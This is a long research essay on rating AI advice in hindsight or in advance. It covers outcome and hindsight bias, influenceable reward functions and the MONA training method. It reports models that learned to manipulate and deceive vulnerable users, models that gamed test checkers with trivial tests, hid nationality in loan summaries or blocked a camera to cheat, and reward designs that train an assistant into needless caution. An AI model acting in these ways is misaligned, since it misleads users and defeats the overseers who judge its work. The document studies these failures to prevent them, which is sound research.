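People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, if people thought an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A company that wants to know what a traveller expected from her itinerary therefore has to ask her before she leaves.

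Later research mostly supports the effect but suggests that it is modest. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.39, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher likelihood than about 65% of people who don't know it do.

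Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science group's record of replications, lists one success, with 890 people and a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of 0.12. The other study also looked at depressive symptoms and may belong to the same project, so it may not be independent evidence.

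### Marking down a decision for bad luck

To study outcome bias separately, researchers have to tell people the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, did this with 20 students. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, students rated the doctor's decision 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. When Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven still showed the bias.

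The students may have suspected that the doctor knew more than the description included. Baron and Hershey therefore used gambles in another experiment and told people to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the results. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result also affected ratings of the safe choice, which were 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid off.

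This last result is a reason to be cautious about oracle hindsight. In the simulated shop, oracle hindsight revealed fixed facts about the televisions that customers didn't buy. If the assistant were recommending holidays, it would also reveal chance events, such as rain on the island a traveller didn't choose, and raters could give the assistant credit for them.

In another of their experiments, outcome bias led people to put more trust in someone who made a bad choice and won than in someone who made a good choice and lost. Participants read about a student who could win $20 by drawing a red card. She chose first from a deck with an unknown share of red cards, then switched to one that was half red. If her first card was black, switching made sense, because the first deck probably had fewer red cards. If it was red, she should have stayed. Among participants who read that she won both times,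 and so had switched when she should have stayed, 13 became more willing to let her choose for them and 1 became less willing. Among those who read that she lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending:

| Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after failure |
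|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The differences were 1.10 standard deviations for the doctor and 0.77 for the patient, much larger than typical hindsight effects. No group rated the decision without an ending, so we can't tell how much success raised the ratings and how much failure lowered them. The study also used only one medical case.

Unlike the students in 1988, most of these people thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 said outcomes shouldn't count, and even those people rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success. Telling raters to ignore the outcome may therefore fail, because many will disagree with the instruction and those who agree may be unable to follow it.

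Advisers face the same problem as the doctors, patients and gamblers these judges rated. Aiyer and colleagues cite research in which investors' trust in financial agents depended on the results of risky investments, even though chance had determined those results. People who follow an AI assistant's pension advice may react the same way.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

Lowering a rating after a bad outcome can be reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can reveal something about what the decision-maker knew, especially when the decision-maker has a reason to hide it. The shoppers were right to lower their ratings of a chatbot after learning that their television lacked 8K resolution, because the chatbot had the product details and misled them.

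The ferry advice can fail in both ways. If the published timetable showed no evening crossing, the missed flight reveals a mistake that the assistant could have avoided by checking. If the ferry's engine failed, the missed flight reveals almost nothing about the quality of the advice. The traveller may not know which happened, and while she is stranded at the quay she has little reason to find out.

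Outcomes can also show that the estimated odds were wrong. One breakdown is weak evidence against a 95% chance of sailing, but if the ferry failed to sail on 30 of 100 evenings, the assistant should stop recommending it.

### When luck averages out

Suppose advice A succeeds 90% of the time, advice B succeeds 60% of the time, and the outcomes are independent. A judge sees one result for each and prefers whichever succeeded.

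| | A succeeds | A fails |
|---|---|---|
| **B succeeds** | 54%: tie | 6%: she prefers B |
| **B fails** | 36%: she prefers A | 4%: tie |

She prefers A in 36% of pairs and B in 6%, and the other 58% are ties. Each verdict for B is unfair to A, but verdicts for A outnumber them six to one. If developers drop the ties and fit a reward model to the rest, A scores about 1.8 points higher than B. Judging by results therefore works here, because luck is a random error that training on many pairs averages out.

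The closer the two pieces of advice are in success rate, the more results it takes to tell which is better. With 20 users for each, B would have more successes than A only about 0.6% of the time. If B succeeded 85% of the time instead of 60%, that figure would rise to about 23%.

Averaging fails when the scores themselves are wrong. Suppose raters give +1 for a success and −10 for a failure. Advice A then averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, and B averages −3.4. A noncommittal reply, such as "it depends on your circumstances", scores 0, which is higher than both. More ratings would only make this result more certain, and a model trained to raise the average would learn to avoid giving advice.

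Whether that is too cautious depends on the real stakes. With a 90% success rate, A is worth following if a failure does less than nine times as much harm as a success does good. If the advice is about stopping a heart medicine, −10 may even be too mild, and the assistant should withhold the advice. But the assistant has learned to be too cautious if the advice is about a restaurant and the −10 reflects an evening's annoyance.

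The rating format also matters. As with the advice to skip travel insurance, choices between pairs don't show the size of a loss. Raters who compare A's result with the empty reply pick A 90% of the time, however bad the failures are. Such choices can make an assistant too bold when failures are truly terrible, while numerical scores can make it too timid when raters exaggerate failures.

### Which failures people look at, and whom they blame

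Even fair scores can produce too much caution if developers are more likely to hear about failures than successes. Baron and Hershey remark that we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. Suppose 1,000 people follow advice A, which succeeds for 900 and fails for 100. If a success is rated +1 and a failure −1, the true average is 0.8. But if all 100 people whose plans failed give a rating and only 90 of the others do, the average is about −0.05, and the empty reply again scores higher.

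People probably complain about empty replies less often than they should. Someone who is told "it depends" and then chooses badly has made the choice herself, so she may never think to report it as the assistant's failure.

In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, people rated doctors and patients about equally after a success, but rated doctors lower than patients after a failure. This suggests that it could matter who appears to have made the decision. An assistant that says "take the evening ferry" resembles the doctor, while one that lists three crossings leaves the decision to the traveller. If people treat assistants like doctors, they will rate the assistant that makes a definite recommendation lower than the one that lists options when the trip goes badly, and about the same when it goes well. People held patients more responsible than doctors for the decision, and held both more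 responsible for successes than for failures, so the doctors' lower ratings can't be explained simply by people holding them more responsible.

Baron and Hershey note two reasons for judging people harshly after serious harm. We often can't tell how careful someone was, so severe damage can be a clue to negligence, and a rule that punishes severe damage may set a clearer precedent. The argument is weaker for AI assistants, because developers can often check which sources the assistant had and what it wrote.

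### Judging the reasoning or judging the result

Judges who ignore the result can ask whether the advice was sensible given what the assistant could have known. They don't have to wait for the outcome, and bad luck, such as a broken engine, can't mislead them. They can also judge a risk before it harms anyone, whereas a rare harm may not show up in the results until after thousands of cases.

The main objection is that they may reward whatever sounds right, as the hurried evaluators did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. Language models used as judges have similar weaknesses. *BiasScope* (2026) describes an "explanation bias", in which models prefer answers with explanations even when the explanations add little value or correctness. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) reports a case in which a model judge gave the top rank to the system that made the worst decisions.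 That system recommended too many interventions, in long and confident prose. The paper compared the decisions with a computed reference, not real outcomes, and calls for tests with other judges and tasks before anyone generalises the finding.

Good writing is less likely to sway a rating once the outcome is known. However well an itinerary is written, the traveler will find out if the ferry isn't running. A disappointing result can also expose weaknesses that readers missed, as with the AI-written research ideas. But ratings based on only a few results can reward luck, and even many results mislead if people exaggerate failures or mostly report them.

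The better choice therefore depends on what the judges can check and how many results they have. If the advice is about an airline's baggage rules, they can compare it with the published rules and ignore how the trip went. No document can settle how many towns fit into a week, so the experiences of a thousand travellers are better evidence than one reader's opinion of the argument. For advice that few people receive, such as how to contest a relative's will, judges have to rely mainly on the reasoning, and they should check whether its claims are true instead of going by how persuasive it sounds.

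### Making hindsight ratings fairer

The simplest precaution is to collect one rating before the outcome and another after it. The first rating records what the traveller thought at the time, which she might otherwise misremember. The difference between the two still reflects both bias and new information she was right to take into account. The survey should therefore also include a question about what went wrong, because an out-of-date timetable and an engine failure call for different responses from the developers.

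It also helps to ask "How did the trip go?" separately from "Was this good advice, given what the assistant could have known?" The first question lets an unhappy traveller record her disappointment. But Baron and Hershey asked specifically about the quality of thinking and still found outcome bias, so the outcome will probably still bias answers to the second question.

Developers can measure the outcome's remaining effect on ratings by comparing people who received the same advice but had different luck. Suppose travellers rate the ferry advice 4.5 stars on average when the ferry runs and 2.5 when it breaks down. Chance decided who was stranded, so the two-star gap comes from the outcome, not the advice. Stranded travellers may also be more likely to reply. If they wrote half the replies, the plain average would be 3.5. Developers who know how often the ferry runs can weight each group by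 its true odds to correct for this. If the ferry runs 95% of the time, the weighted average is 0.95 × 4.5 + 0.05 × 2.5 = 4.4.

Showing raters several possible outcomes makes any one of them less influential. A rater who sees 20 simulated evenings, with the ferry running on 19, can tell that a breakdown is unusual, though this won't help with disasters that the simulator leaves out. In the 1988 experiment, which included the heart and liver cases, students judged both endings of each case and gave them the same rating 46% of the time. Many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. The replication, which showed each person one ending, found larger effects, but it also differed in other ways.

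The order of information may matter too. Aiyer and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Sezer and colleagues in which people showed less outcome bias when the researchers drew attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a judgment. The Colorado Division of Probation Services (2019) similarly advises its staff to consider what was known at the time of a decision before giving feedback on it. A survey could show the traveller the assistant's reasons and the 95% figure before mentioning the missed flight.

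Hiding the outcome from raters is more reliable than asking them to disregard it, since Fischhoff found that telling people to ignore the outcome hardly reduced its influence. One group could judge the advice without learning what happened, while another recorded the results. People who acted on the advice, such as a traveller back from her trip, already know the outcome, so the first group would have to be outsiders.

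Hiding an outcome is much easier with a language model, because developers can leave it out of the prompt. This precaution may be necessary. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study by Matsuura and colleagues in which knowing the outcome shifted models' judgments of clinical timelines in a way that resembles hindsight bias. It also cites *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) for the distinction between telling a model to ignore information and withholding it.

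Jhang tested a different remedy, asking models for five weighted estimates instead of one. Across 45 planned tests covering several biases, only one confirmed effect exceeded the minimum size that Jhang had decided in advance would matter, and that effect was an increase in error in a model that had just been given the outcome.

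## Does rewarding later approval lead an AI to influence the person who approves?

Waiting for the outcome before asking for a rating guards against false optimism, but it also gives an assistant more time to change the person who will rate it. If developers train on ratings that arrive weeks later, the assistant can earn a high rating either by helping the user or by changing how she judges, and developers can't tell which from the rating alone.

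Suppose an AI assistant could give a traveller one of two replies. Reply X is a good itinerary worth 1 to her, and she rates it 1 whenever she is asked. Reply Y is a slightly worse itinerary, worth 0.8, but it is so warm and full of praise that she gradually becomes loyal to the assistant. Her loyalty eventually adds 0.5 to any rating she gives the assistant, so she then rates Y 1.3.

| Ratings that count towards the reply's reward | X | Y | Favoured |
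|---|---|---|---|
| One at the end of the chat, if she forecasts the trip correctly | 1 | 0.8 | X |
| One minutes later, after she sees the true outcome | 1 | 0.8 | X |
| One months later, once she is loyal | 1 | 1.3 | Y |
| One at the end of this chat and one at the end of an equally good chat months later | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 | Y |

If her loyalty adds 0.05 a week, Y scores the same as X after four weeks. The better itinerary would still score higher in a survey after two weeks.

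The last row shows that immediate ratings can create the same incentive. She rates each chat as it ends, but the training also credits the first reply with her rating of the later chat, which her loyalty has raised from 1 to 1.5. The incentive therefore depends on whether her loyalty has time to form before the last rating that counts towards the reply.

Training can turn this small advantage into a large difference in how often an assistant writes each reply. Suppose it writes X and Y equally often at first, and developers then train it on ratings given months later. In the ideal solution described earlier, with the penalty weight β at 0.1, it writes Y 95% of the time after training. This can happen without the assistant intending to win her loyalty, because training makes the higher-scoring reply more likely.

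The example assumes that loyal users give higher ratings, which may be wrong. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who talked to warm chatbots grew more attached to them but found them less engaging. But a developer who rewarded return visits could still end up favouring Y, because attachment may bring people back.

### Before, during or after the change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes this problem mathematically. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that a person scores the same action the same way throughout. The paper instead lets a person's scores depend on her "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions and which the AI's actions can change. Developers then have to decide which version of her should score each action.

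In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes such theories and scores the first showing −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores every showing +100. If the AI stops, he returns to his old self. These are the totals for three steps, counting inaction as 0:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Total for showing theories three times | What the AI gains by doing |
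|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Bob before the first step | −300 | Serving his original wishes, even if he later changes his mind |
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Changing him, if enough steps follow to repay the cost |
| Final reward | Bob after the last step | 300 | Changing him immediately, whatever he wanted before |

With real-time reward, influencing Bob earns more reward than inaction only from the third step. With final reward, it does so after a single step, because Bob, once converted, also scores the step that converted him.

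Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to recommender systems that learn from clicks. They compare final reward to standard RLHF because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when its flattery, authoritative tone or omissions may already have swayed them. A rating given months later is also a final reward, but it gives the assistant much longer to change the person.

Initial reward can still lead an AI to influence the person, even though it looks like the safest choice because the AI gains nothing by making the person easier to please. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when developers recorded his preferences, the AI would keep showing him theories and persuade him again if he began to doubt them.

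Initial reward can also lead an AI to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He does, hates the life, and scores each further step −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because only his original scores count.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find faults in all of them. Some reward influence that people may not want, while others are so cautious that the AI can hardly do anything. The strictest objective allows a strategy only if every version of the person the AI could bring about scores it at least as high as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets that standard. The converted Bob can therefore veto a strategy, although people may disagree about whether his new values should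 have that authority.

### Would a shorter wait remove the incentive?

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, influencing the person is always the best strategy if training counts scores over enough steps. The theorem covers a simplified world in which the AI can change the person once and can't change her back. It requires that her average real-time score after the change be higher than any strategy could achieve without it. The gain then repeats, while any loss from making the change happens only once. For example, if gaining a user's loyalty lowers the total score by 20 points and adds 0.5 to each later rating, the AI makes up the loss after 40 chats.

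But looking only one step ahead also causes problems. A recommender that optimises one step at a time will choose clickbait every time, because clickbait scores well immediately and only later reduces users' trust in the system. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for users' well-being, raises a similar concern about assistants trained on short-term signals and adds that companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes.

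Training over a longer horizon therefore weakens some incentives and strengthens others. Clickbait becomes less attractive because the harm it does lowers later scores. But if loyal users keep giving high scores, the AI has more incentive to win their loyalty, and the scores would not show that the itineraries had got worse.

### Evidence from training and real conversations

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models of that time on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. This targeting is hard to catch because a test with 50 randomly chosen users would include no vulnerable users 36%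 of the time.

The simulated users may have made manipulation look more rewarding than it is with real people. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared human and simulated users and found that the simulated ones were more sycophantic, more interested in a relationship with the AI, and more similar to one another. The 2024 experiments are therefore good evidence that training can produce manipulation when feedback rewards it, but weak evidence about how often real users would reward it.

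*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports milder problems with a chatbot already in use. It describes models that predict whether a user will press thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The developers concluded that these models were unsuitable as a direct training target, partly because they relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns and too little on the quality of the latest reply. A compliment early in a chat could therefore raise the scores of later replies, much as loyalty does in the example. The developers now use these predictions only as extra scores when ranking candidate replies.

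Real users' beliefs can also shift before they rate a conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that when a conversation had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, that potential usually grew as the conversation went on. Claude rarely invented the false beliefs. More often, it validated what users already thought, and they built on its answers without testing them. The study doesn't show that training on ratings caused Claude's behaviour.

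### Approval before the consequences

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose removing later results from the reward, a method they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an AI follows an unwanted strategy that scores well only because several steps work together. For example, an AI might win a user's loyalty in one chat and collect higher ratings in later ones.

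In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. In MONA, an overseer forecasts how useful the action will be, and training uses only this sum:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's forecast of the step's later value

The overseer can be a person, a model or a research team, but can't base the forecast on what the action led to. In the traveller's case, suppose there is no immediate reward and an overseer correctly forecasts that X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0.8. Training then favours X, unaffected by the 1.3 that the traveller would later have given Y.

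Farquhar and colleagues prove that under this rule, training gives the AI no incentive to control later states or later rewards. The AI still has an incentive to influence the overseer's forecast. If Y's warm tone convinces the overseer that Y is worth 1.1, training will favour Y. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent sycophancy within a single reply and recommend combining it with methods that help overseers judge individual steps.

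### Three experiments and the performance cost

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote ten tests for each programming problem and then a program to pass them. An automatic judge checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on good tests it hadn't written.

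In the second experiment, the same kind of model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that income minus expenses predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, while nationality always predicted it. The rewarded decision scored 1 and the other scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

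Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than this by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the new summary warned that she had very little disposable income. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

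The third experiment was a small grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects this, but the agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing two boxes in for twice the reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that a neural network with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. With MONA and perfect forecasts, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

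Farquhar and colleagues also added random errors to the forecasts. With very noisy forecasts, the agent often failed unless training took several future steps into account. It still performed well without cheating over a range of horizons, but developers of a real system might not know where that range lies.

The reward that MONA gives up may come from cheating or from good ideas that the overseer didn't understand. In the programming task, it came from useless tests. In the loan task, MONA's decisions matched the data less often, but the researchers wanted this because the decisions that matched more often used nationality. But in 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a brilliant move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have scored it low, and MONA would have discouraged it.

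With perfect forecasts, MONA can in theory find the best strategy. With forecasts of what would happen if an expert took over after the current step, it earns at least as much reward as the expert. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring first. They proposed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't reliably check.

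### Which error is more dangerous?

RLHS, the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues, is designed for cases where the rater's forecast is wrong. In its simulated shop, customers couldn't check the televisions, but the outcome measure was accurate. MONA is designed for cases where observed results reward the wrong behaviour, as in its loan task, where the outcome measure was faulty because it rewarded discrimination.

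In response to the RLHS proposal, Farquhar and colleagues argue that for future superhuman models, it will be safer to use forecasts and find other ways to prevent sycophancy. To show the danger of hindsight, they replaced the forecast in the loan task with a simulated result. A frozen model read each summary and made the loan decision, and the model that wrote the summary received the reward for that decision. The writing model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model used this information in its decisions.

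This result applies only partly to RLHS. The world model in RLHS doesn't see the conversation, but the simulated customer reads it before she decides, much as the frozen model read the summary. A chatbot that learns to steer her towards high-scoring purchases is working as intended unless the outcome measure is wrong, in which case the training teaches it to steer her towards bad purchases.

Observed results are therefore safer when they capture what the user wanted and the assistant can't influence how anyone records them. For example, a harbour's departure records show whether the ferry sailed, regardless of how much the user likes the assistant. Results are especially useful when the rater can't make a good forecast, as in the shop, and when the assistant has little time to influence her.

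Advance approval is safer when an assistant talks to the same person for months, when that person's opinion is the only record of success, or when the AI can tamper with the record, as an agent with access to a booking system might by marking cancelled trips as completed. But it requires an overseer who understands each step well enough to judge it. MONA also offers no protection within a step, so if developers treat a month of conversation as one step, the assistant can still gain from winning the user's loyalty.

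For some advice, neither an overseer's immediate rating nor the user's later rating is reliable. If someone talks to an assistant about her marriage every evening for a year, an overseer can't forecast the effects well, and by the end the assistant may have shaped her opinion of those effects. Developers would have good reason not to optimise hard for either rating.

### Training overseers on past results

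Developers could combine the two approaches by training overseers on records of what happened to earlier users, then having them judge new replies in advance. This fails if the records contain ratings from months later, because overseers will learn that replies like Y end up with 1.3 and forecast 1.3 for the next one. Training would then favour Y again, although the overseer never saw its consequences. Farquhar and colleagues warn of a similar problem with prediction markets, where people bet on results. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling anyone that the summary cheated. Overseers should therefore learn from results that loyalty can't inflate, such as whether the hotel existed and whether the traveller caught her ferry.

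Heath tried a small version of this in the grid game. Two simple models learned from recorded games to predict whether an action was intended behaviour or cheating, and the difference between their predictions served as the overseer's approval. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence about whether the combination is safe, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. The overseer also needed examples of cheating to learn from. MONA is meant for cases where people can't recognise the cheating, so such examples may not exist.

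Developers can also leave later ratings out of training and use them to check the overseers. Suppose overseers forecast 0.8 for replies like Y, and the travellers' bookings and ferry connections turn out about as well as expected, but the travellers' ratings months later average 1.3. The extra 0.5 would be a reason to check whether the travellers' loyalty has grown, though the overseers may also have missed a real benefit.

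Comparing several signals makes such problems easier to spot. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a model that predicts several user behaviours at different times instead of a single positive reaction. Developers can reward some and penalise others. If an assistant's ratings and return visits rise while users complete fewer of the trips they planned, something other than better itineraries is probably raising the ratings.

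## Is the later judgment the one that should count?

During her holiday, a traveller gives her itinerary two stars because she has to get up at six every morning. A year later she gives it five. Even if nobody has tried to persuade her in between, a company that wants a single score has to choose between the two ratings.

The company has good reason to trust her later rating if she has since read that the later ferries were full all summer, and reason to trust it less if she has forgotten how tired she was. But if she has taken up hiking and now likes early starts, the change in what she wants doesn't favour either rating. Both are accurate, the two stars for how well the trip suited her then and the five stars for how well it would suit her now. Which one should count is a question about authority, which the company can't settle by measuring better.

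### Adding up the moments

One answer is to rely on what she felt at each moment instead of either overall rating. Economists usually infer how much people value something from their choices. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman and colleagues call this *decision utility* and contrast it with *experienced utility*, which is how good or bad something feels. They imagine a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. One gives him a painful shock when he takes out the toast, but he forgets by the next morning, so he has no preference between them. Neither his choices nor a survey the next day would reveal the shock.

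They therefore take the total of the moments as the standard, and count remembered quality as an estimate that can be wrong. They also prove what a person has to accept for this adding up to be right:

- Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad leaves the total unchanged.
- Making any moment better never makes the total worse.
- Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total improves the whole, whatever comes before and after.

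Given some technical assumptions, anyone who accepts all three conditions has to rank experiences by adding up the value of every moment, so the order of the moments doesn't matter.

Many people would reject that conclusion. One couple might quarrel on the first day of a holiday and then make up, while another gets on well all week and quarrels on the last day. If the two holidays contain equally good and bad moments, their totals are the same, but most people would rather have the first. Kahneman and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that the score for each moment must include the effect of earlier events. A kind word, for example, feels different after a quarrel. But the first couple may also care that they settled their quarrel, apart from how any moment felt.

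Weighting each part of an experience by its length raises a similar difficulty. If someone spends nine miserable hours climbing a volcano and one delightful hour at the top, the total is positive only if the delight was more than nine times as intense as the misery. They may think the climb was worth it even if the delight was much weaker than that, because they wanted to have climbed a volcano. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, discusses philosophical problems with treating the parts of an experience as separable and with ignoring when each moment occurs. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that it may be hard to find episodes that don't depend on others in the person's life and whose scores capture everything relevant.

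Kahneman and colleagues say that their theory applies only where a separate value judgment has already made experienced utility a relevant standard, so they don't claim that feelings are all that matters. That standard is easy to accept for a painful medical procedure and much harder to accept for a degree or a marriage. A company that treats ratings from the middle of a trip as the truth about the trip has made this value judgment, knowingly or not.

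Memories have some value even by this standard, because the pleasure of looking back counts as more good moments. One of their examples of an outcome includes both a safari in Kenya and the slide shows and storytelling that follow.

### Which rating predicts what people want to do again?

Later ratings have a practical advantage because they seem to better predict what people want to repeat. In *What to Do on Spring Break*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) followed 41 students before, during and after holidays that lasted eight days on average. The students first predicted how they would feel. During the holiday, a pocket computer prompted them seven times a day to record how they were feeling. They rated the holiday from memory a few days after it ended and again about four weeks after it ended. A week after that second rating, they said on a scale from 1 to 7 whether they would take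 the same trip again.

Both the predictions and the memories were at least 0.6 standard deviations more favourable than the students' average ratings during the trip. But the students also predicted and remembered more bad feelings than they had reported at the time. Wirtz and colleagues suggest that people overlook the many neutral moments between the events they picture or recall.

Students who had enjoyed the trip more at the time were more eager to repeat it. However, after controlling for how they remembered the trip, neither their predictions nor their ratings during it helped to predict whether they wanted to repeat it. Their predictions did seem to influence their memories, beyond what the trip itself explained.

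With 41 students, the study could easily have missed a small direct effect of the experience. The last memory rating also came only a week before the question about going again, so the two answers may have matched partly because the students gave them close together. But the ratings during the trip were averages of dozens of reports, which made them more reliable and should have helped them predict the answer about going again. Nobody checked whether the students went again.

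A company that wants to know whether the traveller will use its assistant again should therefore probably ask her later. Whether she should use it again is a separate question. The man with the toasters also acts on his memory, and he goes back to the shock as a result. Schwarz and Xu (2011) argue in *Why don't we learn from poor choices* that people find it hard to learn from experience because their expectations, choices and memories agree with one another. A traveller who believes she loves packed holidays may book one, remember it fondly and book another, even though each one exhausts her. Mitchell's team found that cyclists remembered a wet and tiring three-week tour more fondly than they had described it on the road. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Mitchell cautioned that rosy memories may help explain why people repeat mistakes.

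### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often use the approval they expect to feel later as a reason to act now. The philosopher Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, gives the example of staying in to work on a paper instead of seeing a film, because tomorrow she will be glad she did. She sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. I will later be glad that I made this choice, and my gladness will be reasonable and won't rest on misleading evidence.
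2. If I can expect to have a reasonable preference later, when I will be in no worse a position to know the facts or judge what is valuable, I should have that preference now.
3. So I should now prefer to make this choice.
4. So I should make it.

Developers who train an assistant to earn approval in hindsight rely on something like step 2 on behalf of their users.

Harman argues that what we can reasonably prefer changes over time, because it depends partly on whom we love. Step 2 is tempting because a similar principle seems right for beliefs. If you can tell that tomorrow, with better evidence, you will believe the ferry is cancelled, you should believe it today. This works because the standard for a belief is always whether it is true, and the truth about the ferry stays the same from one day to the next.

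Harman's example is a fourteen-year-old girl considering having a child. The girl can predict she would love the child and be glad she had it. Her gladness would be reasonable, even if she recognised that her life would have gone better had she waited. But she doesn't love this child yet, so her future gladness doesn't justify conceiving now. If she waits, she will probably be just as glad of a different child. Harman's other main example, parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby, is more controversial, as she acknowledges, because she assumes the parents ought to prefer the implant.

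Comparing how glad people are doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. She would be passionately glad if she had the child but only mildly glad if she stopped at four, because people feel less strongly about a prudent choice than about a child they love. Average ratings collected years later could mislead a company in the same way.

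An itinerary can create attachments too. Suppose an out-of-date timetable in the itinerary strands a traveller on the wrong island, where she meets her future husband. Ten years later, she gives the itinerary five stars and wouldn't want it changed. Her rating is reasonable, but the developers should still fix the timetable.

Harman doesn't dismiss later gladness altogether. She expects to be glad she worked on her paper because working on it really is the better choice, so her gladness is a sign that she should do it. In her view, gladness is usually good evidence, but some facts can defeat it:

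- It is unreasonable, as when a drug leaves someone happy with terrible decisions.
- It comes from misleading evidence.
- It comes from love for or attachment to someone.
- It comes from being unable to identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

### When the rater has become a different sort of person

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls some experiences *transformative* because they change both what people know and what they want. Her main example is becoming a parent. In *Transformative Choice* (2015), she argues that someone who doesn't know what being a parent is like can't rationally decide to become one based on what she thinks it would be like for her. Parenthood also tends to change people's preferences, so even with a perfect forecast, she wouldn't know whether to use her current preferences or the ones she would have as a parent.

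If only people who have been through an experience know what it is like, their later ratings deserve more weight. But if the experience also gave them new preferences, those ratings may be a poor guide to what they wanted when they asked for advice.

One reply is that people can learn from others. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that a woman can decide rationally by relying on what mothers say about the value of having children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes a similar argument that it is rational to look inside a mystery box if everyone who looks has a good experience that they can't describe. Paul answers that someone who chooses this way isn't choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like. Harman discusses a different worry, that parents' testimony may be unreliable because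 they are glad their own children exist. Collecting more later ratings wouldn't remove that problem if all the raters had formed the same kind of attachment.

Richard Pettigrew gives every version of the person a say. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate, he treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, on whose behalf the present self decides. The value of an outcome to the whole person is then

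sum over selves of (weight of the self) × (value of the outcome to that self)

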